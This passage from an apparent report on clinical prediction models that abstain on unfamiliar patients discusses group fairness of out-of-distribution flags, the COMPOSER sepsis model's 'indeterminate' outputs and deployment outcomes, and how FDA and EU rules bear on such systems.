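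These figures come from tests that left a whole group out, but most hospitals will have some patients from every group. There seems to be no published study of how the rate of reconstruction-error flags varies by sex, ethnicity and age in that situation. Such a study would need about 430 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 5% and 10%.

A difference in flag rates would be hard to interpret without outcomes. Older patients are often sicker, so they might be flagged more often for that reason. Peracchio and colleagues add that most methods for making a model fairer assume that new patients come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption that fails for the patients the flag is meant to catch.

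A hospital could calibrate the threshold separately for each group so that every group has the same false-alarm rate. Like local calibration at a new hospital, this could hide that the model had too little training data on some patients, so the hospital should first compare the model's accuracy on unflagged patients across groups.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that abstains

The best-documented clinical system that declines to predict for unfamiliar patients is COMPOSER, which researchers at the University of California San Diego built to predict sepsis. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its development and testing on 515,720 patients from two American health systems. A network first turns each patient's record into a short list of internal values designed to depend little on which measurements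 are missing. To detect unfamiliar patients, the software compares these values with two stored sets of examples, one from septic and one from non-septic patients, instead of using reconstruction error. If the values do not fit the examples at a chosen confidence level, the software returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

Keeping a separate set of septic examples addresses the rare-outcome problem, because a septic patient does not have to resemble the much larger non-septic group to avoid rejection. Separate sets also allow the rejection rate to be adjusted independently for each group. In intensive care, the software rejected 12% to 14% of prediction windows for septic patients and 25% to 28% for the others. In emergency departments, it rejected 7% to 10% for septic patients and 14% to 16% for the others. Across the test groups, a median of 1.1% of septic patients had every window from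 their septic period rejected.

At the second health system's intensive-care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary network. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The share of alarms that were correct was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's treatment of missing data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining.

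*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the use of COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. Nurses received an alert when the predicted risk was high, about 1.65 per nurse per month. The study compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, so the estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives.

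This estimate combines an observed fall of 0.8 points, from a pre-launch mortality of 10.3%, with a forecast rise of 1.1 points that did not happen. The departments also recorded more septic patients per day after the launch (7.9, up from 7.2). If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the mortality rate would fall without any lives being saved, but patients' measured severity at the onset of sepsis was the same in both periods. The reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no control group and did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

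Both departments used the complete system, so the study can't show whether "indeterminate" results helped anyone, though it is reasonable evidence that a model that abstains can fit into emergency care. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that still rejects OOD records and adds a language model to weigh 19 possible diagnoses when the risk is in an uncertain range. COMPOSER is now part of the commercial platform of Clairyon (2026), a San Diego company.

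Shashikumar and colleagues admit it is unclear what a clinician should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest separating these cases by predicted risk and by the amount of missing data, since a patient with too little data might only need more tests. They also propose tracking the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results and using a rise to trigger a planned model update.

### What regulators ask

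Regulators' published requirements focus more on a clinical model's results than on how familiar its inputs are. According to Shashikumar and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats false positives and false negatives as key factors when it weighs a device's benefits against its risks. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the agency cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the tutorial on the density and local fit principles, directs the laboratory that developed the system. It reportedly detects sepsis earlier and reduces deaths by almost 20%.

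False negatives are harder to count when a model can abstain. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80 of 100 septic patients, misses 12 and returns "indeterminate" for 8. Its sensitivity is 87% if the developer excludes the indeterminate patients and 80% if the developer counts them as missed. A regulator comparing two devices needs to know which method each developer used and what share of patients each device gives no answer for.

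The European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, published in 2020, includes reliability under its requirement for technical robustness and safety, and Peracchio and colleagues present RelAI as a way to meet that requirement. The list is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will be binding. The Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, though these rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither document prescribes a detector or a threshold, so a hospital that adopts reconstruction error must justify which patients it flags and what clinicians do next.
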